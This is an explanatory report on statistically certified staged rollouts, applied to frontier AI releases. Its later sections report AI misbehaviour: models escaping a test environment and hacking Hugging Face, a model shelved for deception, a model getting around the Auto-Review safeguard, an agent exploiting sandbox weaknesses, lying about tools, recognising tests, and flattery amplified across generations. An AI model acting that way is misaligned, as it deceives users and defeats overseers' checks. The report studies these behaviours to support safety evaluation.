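The last column is 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below one third, so convergence is proven only for κ in that range. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on convergence. It holds separately in each round, with a small chance of error that adds up over rounds.

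The one-third condition comes from the case where the margin has to grow. If the first margin is too wide and the operator measures *q* exactly, the formulas imply that the margin only shrinks. Each round then multiplies the distance by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 whenever κ is below 1. This may explain why the method also settled in a test with small drones, where κ was 0.6. The margin in that test fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one round and to about 1 after five.

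In the car simulation, the method kept its 90% guarantee throughout. With a simpler rule that recalibrated every round but ignored how the pedestrian would react, the pedestrian left the predicted region in almost every early run. The drone test provides little evidence about safety. No drone crashed under any method, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions.

The main difficulty is finding κ. The proven formula for the pedestrian's sensitivity can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory, so it soon becomes far too cautious. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating both sensitivities by trying a range of margins and taking the steepest change. Outside a simulator, that could mean trying margins that nobody has certified. The method also assumes that the pedestrian reacts only to the current plan, so it doesn't cover effects that build up over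 rounds, such as wear in the robot or fraudsters learning how the shop works.

### When no candidate passes

A rollout can also fail by making no progress. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues returns the same result, "No Solution Found", when the log is too small, when it contains the wrong data, and when the running policy is already close to the best. These cases need different responses, and the importance weights help to distinguish them.

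The most common diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This is the measure used earlier for how many of a candidate's own cases a log is worth. For the shop's first 1,000 cases:

| Candidate | Effective sample size | Average weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% refunds | 377 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 50% refunds | 78 | 1.00 | 25 |
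| Always refund | 20 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 2% refunds, 10% telephone calls | 1,000 | 0.90 | 1 |

If the 20% candidate fails, the shop may just need more data of the same kind. For the always-refund policy, whose effective sample size is only 20, it is better to change what the system logs. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends raising a small effective sample size by logging with less extreme probabilities or by choosing a candidate that gives more probability to the logged actions.

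The last row shows where this diagnostic fails. The log contains no telephone calls, yet the effective sample size looks perfect because the remaining weights are nearly equal. The problem shows up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.90 here because a tenth of the candidate's decisions never occur in the log. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) therefore checks the average weight and the width of the confidence interval as well as the effective sample size.

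If all these checks look good and candidates still fail, the running policy may be close to the best. To find out, the operator can compute an *upper* confidence bound on each candidate's improvement over the running policy. If every bound is too small to matter, the rollout has reached its goal, at least among policies that the log covers. A policy that uses actions the system hasn't tried may still be much better.

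In medical records, coverage can become very poor over several decisions. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), the fixed-choice policy closest to the doctors' own had an average effective sample of 167 out of 3,855 patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, reports an effective sample of 94 out of 44,894 and a largest weight of almost 10^15. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), one learned policy had an effective sample of 1.0 out of 500, so a single patient determined almost the whole estimate.

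The effective sample size can also be too high because the trajectories with the largest weights are too rare to have occurred yet. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) addresses this by fitting a standard curve for extreme values to the largest weights, about 95 of them in a log of 1,000. The curve's shape parameter, *k̂*, measures how heavy the tail is. According to *Importance Sampling Methods for Bayesian Inference with Partitioned Data* (2022), estimates tend to be good when *k̂* is below 0.5, usable up to 0.7 if the operator smooths the largest weights, and unreliable above that.

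### Wrong propensities and hidden information

Suppose a software fault makes the shop refund in 4% of cases while the log still records the probability as 2%. The log then has about 40 refunds instead of 20, and each still gets a weight of 10 for the 20% candidate. The estimated success rate rises from 62% to 75%, and the whole increase is error. The fault again shows up in the average weight, which rises to 1.18, while chance alone would rarely move it more than 0.08 from 1.

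Errors can cancel in the overall average, for example if the system refunds 4% of small orders and no large ones. The operator should therefore also compare recorded propensities with actual frequencies within groups of similar cases. If nobody recorded the propensities, the operator has to estimate them, and *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) notes that importance weighting may then be biased.

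Hidden information is harder to detect. Suppose employees made the logged decisions. Whatever the shop does, half the customers are easy to satisfy and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 40% of the time. The employees can tell them apart by phone and refund only the easy ones. The log, which doesn't record what the employees heard, shows an 80% success rate for refunds and about 60% for articles. Refunds appear to add 20 points even though they make no difference. More data would make the operator more confident in this false effect, and the average weight would still look normal.

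As a further check, the stroke study compared two methods of estimating the new policy's value. Their estimates differed by 0.055 with the original reward, above the study's limit of 0.02, and by 0.007 after an adjustment for confounding. Agreement between the methods is reassuring but doesn't rule out hidden information, because both use the same records.

Randomising decisions reliably fixes the problem. Once the shop's system chooses refunds at random with known probabilities, their measured success rate falls to 60% and is no longer misleading. A staged rollout is therefore most vulnerable at its first stage, when the log may come from human decisions. The problem can return later if employees override the system for reasons they don't record.

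### Outcomes that arrive after the next stage has begun

The shop waits a week to count a success, but some consequences take longer to appear. Suppose the shop needs 60 days to discover that a refund claim was fraudulent, and it starts a new stage every week. By the time it discovers the first frauds, it will have started eight more stages, each certified without that information.

The operator can check whether stages are too short for the outcome by recomputing the results of old stages as outcomes arrive. If the success rates of finished stages keep falling after their certificates were issued, the stages are too short. A late result counts toward the policy that made the decision, even if a different policy is running when the result arrives.

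Waiting for all outcomes is the safest remedy, but it makes every stage last at least as long as the delay. The operator could instead count unresolved cases as failures, which keeps the lower bound valid when outcomes are never negative. This is useful only when few cases are unresolved. If 10% of the shop's cases were still open, the estimate for the 20% refund policy would fall from 62% to about 56%, and its lower bound would be well below the threshold. The operator could also measure a faster substitute outcome, but the certificate would cover only the substitute.

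### Rare harm and the rule of three

A certificate on average reward can miss rare disasters. Suppose a new policy raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, but one case in 10,000 causes a loss worth 1,000 successes. Those disasters lose an average of 0.1 successes per case, twice the gain. There is a 90% chance that a stage of 1,000 cases will contain no disaster. Even if one occurs, it will look like an ordinary failure in a log that records only successes and failures.

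The operator should therefore count serious failures separately. If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, *n* uses without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For a thousand uses, that limit is about 0.3%. Getting it below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 uses without a failure, and getting it below one in a million takes 3 million. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

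The rule applies to cases handled by the policy itself. For a candidate that has never run, the operator has to multiply the limit by the largest possible importance weight, and the log must cover every action the candidate takes. If the shop's first 1,000 cases contained no serious failure, the limit is 3% for the 20% refund policy and 15% for always refunding. These larger limits are one reason to increase exposure slowly even after a policy has passed its test.

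The uses also need to be independent. If a fault affects everyone who uses a certain bank, 1,000 payments through other banks provide no evidence about it. If one customer accounts for 500 of the uses, those 500 may provide little more evidence than one use. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, so it gives little protection against fraudsters who are still looking for a weakness.

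### Rewards that miss the real goal

The shop counts every customer who stays silent for a week as a success, including those who have given up. This reward is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the shop wants. If the support system learns to send long, discouraging replies, the proxy can improve while customers become less satisfied. The certificate remains correct about the proxy, but it doesn't cover customer satisfaction.

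A staged rollout can make a proxy for satisfaction less reliable over time. The proxy may have tracked satisfaction well under the first policy, but each later stage selects policies that score higher on the proxy and moves further from the conditions in which anyone checked it. The usual sign is that the proxy keeps rising while an independent measure, such as repeat purchases, stays flat or falls.

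One remedy is to audit a random sample of cases at every stage and use it to correct the proxy. The correction has the same form as the one Liu and colleagues use for old data. Suppose the proxy shows a 70% success rate in 10,000 cases. The shop calls 500 randomly chosen customers and finds that 60 of them, or 12%, had given up even though the proxy counted them as successes. The corrected success rate is 58%, with a lower bound of about 55.5%, so the policy narrowly passes the 55% threshold. With the 500 audited cases alone, the lower bound would have been 54.4% and the policy would have failed.

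The audit has to measure the real goal better than the proxy does, but customers who have given up may not answer the phone. If the shop counts everyone who doesn't answer as satisfied, the audit will have the same error as the proxy. Counting them as failures is safer, but a good policy may then fail its test.

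## What staged releases of frontier AI models record

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also release them in stages, mainly to limit misuse while they test and strengthen safeguards. OpenAI set an early precedent in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November. In 2026, the stages usually differ in who may use a model or what they may use it for.

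### Selected customers first

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, citing security concerns. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI first gave access to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week and release the model broadly within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

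These stages widened access to the model without changing it. Before the launch, OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its own safeguards, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. The criteria, if any, that the first 20 companies' use had to meet before others could join are not public. A presidential order from the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before a broader release, according to Fortune (2026). The 30-day limit caps the length of the government's review without specifying what the review must find.

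Google made a similar decision on its own initiative. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Vetted cybersecurity defenders got the model first, without its cyber guardrails, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. Google's programme for such users prioritises organisations like governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Schenck (2026) wrote in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough. Thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers, according to Kavukcuoglu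 (2026) in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

The defenders therefore tried a different policy from the one Google planned for everyone else. Guardrails change how likely the system is to give each answer, so a version with guardrails counts as a new candidate policy. Google could use the defenders' sessions to see what Argon does without guardrails, which is useful for designing them, but it had to test separately how well the guardrails work.

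### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic varies the permitted uses as well as the users. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organisations, because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release. Less than three months later it released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. The US government soon ordered restrictions on both, so Anthropic took them offline. No published measurement supported this rollback, and Anthropic later restored access.

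In November, Anthropic used the same arrangement for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Both are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

The safeguards also limit what Anthropic can learn from the public version. When a request to Fable 5 concerned a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, might answer instead, according to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In those cases, the log contains the question and the older model's answer, but not what Fable 5 would have written.

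Anthropic can still use the questions, because it keeps business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days for safety purposes. Reviewers could check whether the safeguards are blocking harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced such false positives. Of the changes described here, this is the closest to a step in the certified loop, since it widened what an existing public system does. But reviewing blocked questions only shows how many were harmless. Anthropic needs other evidence, such as tests by its own staff or results from Mythos users, to learn what happens when a looser safeguard lets a dangerous question through.

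### A model that failed its tests

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI learned of this only a week later. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly and raised its thresholds for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Internal use has in effect become a stage with its own test, because OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, can block a model before employees start using it.

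On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

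This outcome resembles a failed test in Daedalus. If OpenAI used the first failure to improve the next model and then repeated the same tests, the second result would be weaker evidence than the first. The same is true when Daedalus2 reuses its test data. It isn't public how much the tests for the two models overlapped, or what score either model had to reach.

### What these releases share with the certified loop

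| Release | What the stages change | What the developer records | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Number of customers | Details not public | Government approval of each customer |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Users and guardrails | Usage logs, among other signals | Google's judgement that the model is robust enough |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Permitted uses | Business traffic, for 30 days under the policy introduced with Fable 5 | A successful application for Mythos |
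| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing, since OpenAI stopped the release | Alignment test results, not published in full | Meeting OpenAI's alignment standard |

Most of these releases have some kind of baseline. OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, and reports that Astra is significantly better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. As with the shop, comparing each model only with the one before it would let small losses add up.

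The companies also set thresholds in advance, but the published ones mostly describe capabilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to Hyrax (2026), which quotes the full definition, this rating requires safeguards during development as well as at release. GPT-6 Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI planned to release.

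A policy that clears a certificate's threshold can be deployed, but a model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger protection first. Somebody then has to judge whether that protection is good enough. According to Google (2026), its Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an idea of the evidence available for such a decision. It covers weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control, along with outside testing and attempts to break the safeguards. A panel can weigh all of this together, which isn't possible with a single lower bound, but nobody can calculate how often such a panel would approve an unsafe model.

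The biggest difference is who gets access. The certified loop assigns users at random, whereas developers and officials choose first users they trust for a frontier model. Suppose 20 vetted companies send a million requests and none of them attempts an attack. By the rule of three, attacks make up less than about three in a million requests from companies like these. We can infer almost nothing from this about the public, which includes people the vetting was meant to exclude.

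Random assignment would give better evidence than selecting trusted users, but it would be riskier. A developer that gave a dangerous model to a random 1% of its users would also give it to about 1% of the would-be attackers among them, and one successful attack could be a disaster. Selecting trusted users makes sense when the worst case is that bad, but the first stage then provides little evidence about misuse in the second. A developer could still measure ordinary errors by randomising within the trusted group, for example by giving half of the eligible companies access a week earlier.

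### Replaying logged conversations

A developer can give an unreleased language model the same prompt that a user sent to the old one. A grader then scores the new reply, and the score serves as the outcome, so no user has to see the reply. The shop can't test a new policy on its logged cases this way, because when its log shows that a customer received a help article, nobody can find out how that customer would have reacted to a refund.

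This avoids importance weighting, which would rarely work for whole replies. Suppose that, in replies the candidate model would write, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the old model's averages 0.1 per token (a word or part of a word), a difference of about 10%. Over 500 tokens the logarithms add up to 50, so by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule an accurate estimate would need around exp(50), or 5 × 10²¹, logged replies.

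Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the replay method at OpenAI. It has five steps:

1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade them for each known kind, and treat the resulting rates as forecasts.
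5. If the candidate is released, grade its real conversations in the same way and compare.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. The table shows five of them, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
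|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The real rate of this behavior was 21 times the forecast, the largest error in the study.

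The method was better at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, the rates of disallowed content, such as hate or violence, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, in seven. With small changes included, replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

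For GPT-5.4, though, replay's average score was no better than that of assuming every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, although replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The main hypothesis that Williams and colleagues had preregistered therefore failed. They registered their first forecasts before the release, then improved the method and revised the forecasts afterwards without seeing the real results. The forecasts in the table are therefore blind, but OpenAI didn't have all of them when it released the model.

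The last two rows of the table matter most for certification. In both, replay forecast an improvement, but the behaviour became more common. A confidence bound would not have helped much, because it covers only sampling error and the forecast error mostly had another cause. If the forecast for calculator hacking had come from five cases in 300,000 replies, the 95% upper limit would have been about 3.5 per 100,000, a tenth of the real rate.

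To find that cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so the prompts were necessarily the right ones. The largest errors remained, which means they came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live system. With a perfect test setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers have since fixed one likely cause, a difference in how the two systems generated replies. An operator could run the same check on the current model before each release and refuse to issue a certificate if the replay doesn't reproduce the model's known rates.

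Models can often recognise ordinary safety tests, and replay reduces this problem too. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of traditional tests. This matters more for recent models, as GPT-6 Astra mentioned evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. According to Transformer, this led Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, to conclude that its tests of Astra were less useful.

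Replay is unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one. The grader can also miss deception if the candidate hides the reasoning that the grader relies on. Certification by replay therefore depends on the grader as well as the log, and the grader's judgement is a proxy, like the shop's week of silence.

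### Why long tasks are harder to replay

A reply in a chat depends on the conversation so far, which is in the log. But an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by running programs, editing files and using websites, soon reaches situations that were never logged. For example, if the old model began a repair by reading a file and the candidate begins by running a test, the log doesn't show what that test would have printed. If a candidate departs from the logged actions at 5% of steps, only about 8% of its trajectories still match the log after 50 steps, and about one in 28,000 after 200. Some agent tasks involve hundreds of steps.

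Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, because a candidate acting on the real systems could leak data or damage files during the test meant to prevent such harm. To make the imitation more realistic, they gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

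The test covered about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the additions, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulated response can be convincing and still be wrong. If the simulator reports that a program works when it would really have crashed, the candidate is never tested on the crash, and such failures often provoke misbehaviour. The original session also becomes less useful as the candidate's actions diverge from it. Replay is therefore least reliable for candidates that approach a task very differently from the original model, and importance weighting has the same weakness.

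OpenAI has since used the method for GPT-6 Astra. In a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Astra never tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review, while Sol did in 5% of cases. This is good evidence of improvement on familiar tasks. But even if a behaviour never appears in 54,000 independent tasks, the rule of three only gives an upper bound on its rate of about one in 18,000.

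### When users' choices become training data

Conversations can also shape the next model directly, because users publish some of a model's answers on the web and developers train later models on web text. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) simulated this process in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, using Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and three kinds of planning puzzle. One of them, Blocksworld, involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

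In each generation, the model attempted 1,000 puzzles of one kind. A program that checks plans stood in for the users and discarded every wrong answer. For each puzzle, the researchers kept the shortest correct plan found in any generation so far, and they trained the next generation on these plans. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had risen by 196% in two of the three domains and by 401% in the third. Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the first model's plans had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

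Discarding wrong answers caused most of the gain. In a Blocksworld comparison, the model went from solving 52 puzzles to 154 after five generations. When wrong answers were kept, it reached only 79, although it trained on 4,017 answers instead of 356. The results come from the same puzzles that supplied the training data, so they don't show how well the skill transfers to new ones.

Corrêa and colleagues also proved that this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning. A standard algorithm called REINFORCE changes the model in the direction

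average over all answers of (reward × gradient of the answer's log-probability).

If kept answers have a reward of 1 and discarded ones a reward of 0, the discarded answers drop out of the sum, leaving the average gradient over the kept answers multiplied by the share that were kept. Ordinary training on the kept answers moves the model in the same direction, but with a different step size. Answers from earlier generations enter the sum with importance weights. So whoever selects the answers is implicitly setting a reward.

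In the experiment, that reward was correctness. Real users may select for something else. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering, and users publish 30% of flattering answers but only 10% of the others. Flattering answers then make up 25% of the published text. If each new model reproduces the mix in its training data, that share rises to 50%, 75% and 90% over the next three generations. Real training data are much more varied, so the change would be slower, but the developer might not notice the cause. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward could work against a model's safety training.

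The developer can't correct for this selection by reweighting, because nobody records how likely users were to publish each answer. But it can run the same logged prompts through every generation and compare the answers with the first model's. In the example, each generation is at most 25 percentage points more flattering than the one before, but the fourth is 80 points more flattering than the original.

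## Whether stages can keep pace with jumps in capability

A staged rollout works only if the last log covers each new candidate and the operator can finish a stage before the system changes again. Frontier AI models arguably meet neither condition. A new model differs greatly from the old one and can do things that no earlier log contains. The developer may also have collected little evidence about it by the time its successor is ready.

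### The distance between two models

Suppose a language model is choosing between two equally likely words, and an update shifts the odds to 55% and 45%. By the formula for step size given earlier, this shift has a χ² of 0.01. If every token in a reply changes by that much, independently of the others, the average squared weight is 1.01 raised to the number of tokens:

| Tokens in the reply | Average squared weight |
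|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 145 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 |
| 2,000 | 440 million |
| 10,000 | over 10 to the power 43 |

If each reply is 1,000 tokens long, the operator would need about 21,000 logged replies to learn as much as from one reply by the updated model. An agent can easily write 10,000 tokens during a task, and no log is large enough for replies of that length.

If the developer makes the same shift in three equal steps, each step has about a ninth of the χ², and the average square for 1,000 tokens is about 3. For 10,000 tokens, seven steps keep the average square below 10. The number of steps needed grows with the square root of the length, as it did for the shop.

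Getting intermediate models is the harder problem. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, so the developer can save and deploy as many versions along the way as it likes. A model trained from scratch has no such series of versions linking it to the old one, and its χ² per token is probably much larger than 0.01. The developer could create intermediate models by drawing each token at random from either the old or the new model, but the resulting text might be worse than what either model writes alone.

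A developer can also avoid relying on the old log by giving the new model a small random share of conversations, as the shop could with its 1% share. This works however much the models differ, but it exposes some users to an uncertified model. The χ² calculation also overstates the distance that matters for safety, because it counts harmless rewording as much as a dangerous change. A developer therefore can't certify a very different model using only its predecessor's log, but can still run stages.

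### Abilities that no earlier log contains

The shop's log contained no telephone calls, but the shop knew that calls were possible and could give them a small probability. A developer can't do this for an ability it hasn't thought of, and the old model may be unable to show the ability at all. OpenAI described a long-running model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated test environment to finish a task, where earlier models had given up.

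Many gains in capability are less abrupt. If the old model solved a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and the new one solves it half the time, a million of the old model's logged attempts include about 1,000 solutions, and the developer can check what they led to. But a developer usually can't tell beforehand whether the next model will do familiar things more often or do something new.

### How much changes during a stage

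METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the time horizon grows as follows:

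| Length of stage | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1-fold |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold |

Task length does not measure the distance between policies. A model might complete much longer tasks after a small change in how often it checks its work, or change its whole style of writing without completing longer ones. Task length is also an uneven measure of ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

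Progress also comes in jumps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. Steady doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 8 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the jump may have been negligible or more than tenfold. The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

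Another measure, log-perplexity, comes closer to a distance between policies because it compares the probabilities that models give to the same text. Lower values mean better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models, measured on the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If these are natural logarithms per token, then at the recent rate a model would give a typical 1,000-token passage about 440,000 times the probability that a model from a month earlier gave it. The figures describe base models, before the training that turns them into assistants, so they don't give a χ² for the deployed versions. But they suggest that models only a month apart can differ a lot over a long reply.

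A stage of fixed length also covers more progress than it used to. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Whether a stage can keep up probably depends most on how quickly the developer can grade relevant cases. By the rule of three, showing that a serious failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 independent tasks with no such failure. A developer that can reliably grade 1,000 tasks a day needs 30 days, during which task length grows by about a fifth. At 100 tasks a day it needs 300 days, and task length grows almost sevenfold. Longer tasks also make it harder to keep up, because they take longer to run and check.

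### Carrying confidence over to the next version

If evidence about one version counted towards the next, the developer wouldn't have to start again after every release. Engineers who assess self-driving cars face the same problem. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) proposed "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes it as combining staged deployment with a cautious forecast of failure-free operation over a limited period. The early stages limit the risk, and safe operation during them strengthens the forecast for later stages.

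A simplified calculation shows the logic. Suppose that before launch, an assessor thinks there is a probability θ that the system has no fault of a certain dangerous kind. If it does have one, each case fails independently with an unknown probability *p*. After *n* cases without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* is

(1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*).

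Since the assessor doesn't know *p*, they use whichever value gives the highest risk. A large *p* would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a tiny one probably won't cause one soon, so the worst value lies in between. For large *n*, the result depends only on θ and on the size of the next stage relative to the record so far:

| Size of the next stage | Highest risk of failure, θ = 90% | Highest risk of failure, θ = 50% |
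|---|---|---|
| A tenth of all cases so far | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| As many as all cases so far | 2.6% | 17% |
| Ten times all cases so far | 7.3% | 40% |

An operator who starts at 90% can therefore keep doubling the total number of cases, with a risk of at most 2.6% each time. But θ must come from outside the operating record, such as from an analysis of the design, and the system and its surroundings must stay the same.

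A new version violates that last condition. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, and plans a first stage as large as the old version's record. If the new version is no worse, the 2.6% limit still applies. If it is worse, the assessor has to assume that it will fail. The combined limit is 0.95 × 2.6% + 5%, or about 7.5%. The limit can't fall below 5% however long the old version runs safely, because the 5% comes from doubt about the change.

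*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* also describes later work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that applies evidence about a system to its changed version by assuming that the change is an improvement. Engineers may be able to justify that assumption for a small bug fix by inspecting the code, but developers can't yet inspect a newly trained model thoroughly enough to do the same.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on a less formal version of this reasoning. It claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. Anthropic supports this with other evidence, including alignment tests and an analysis of how it trained the models. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which corresponds to the 5% doubt in the calculation above.

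### What current evidence can rule out

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. Its best guess, given in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. The main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the adequacy of the safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

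In a staged rollout, if part of the safety case rests on evidence that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the developer has to replace that part after every large jump in capability, because the evidence can't carry over to a much stronger model. Evidence that the model is well aligned might carry over to a successor trained in a similar way.

METR reached a similar verdict in two reviews of the risk that models automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The evidence included an employee survey with too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed partly because of evidence that emerged after the release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had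 automated a key field. Such evidence can help justify the next stage, but it wasn't available when Anthropic released the model.

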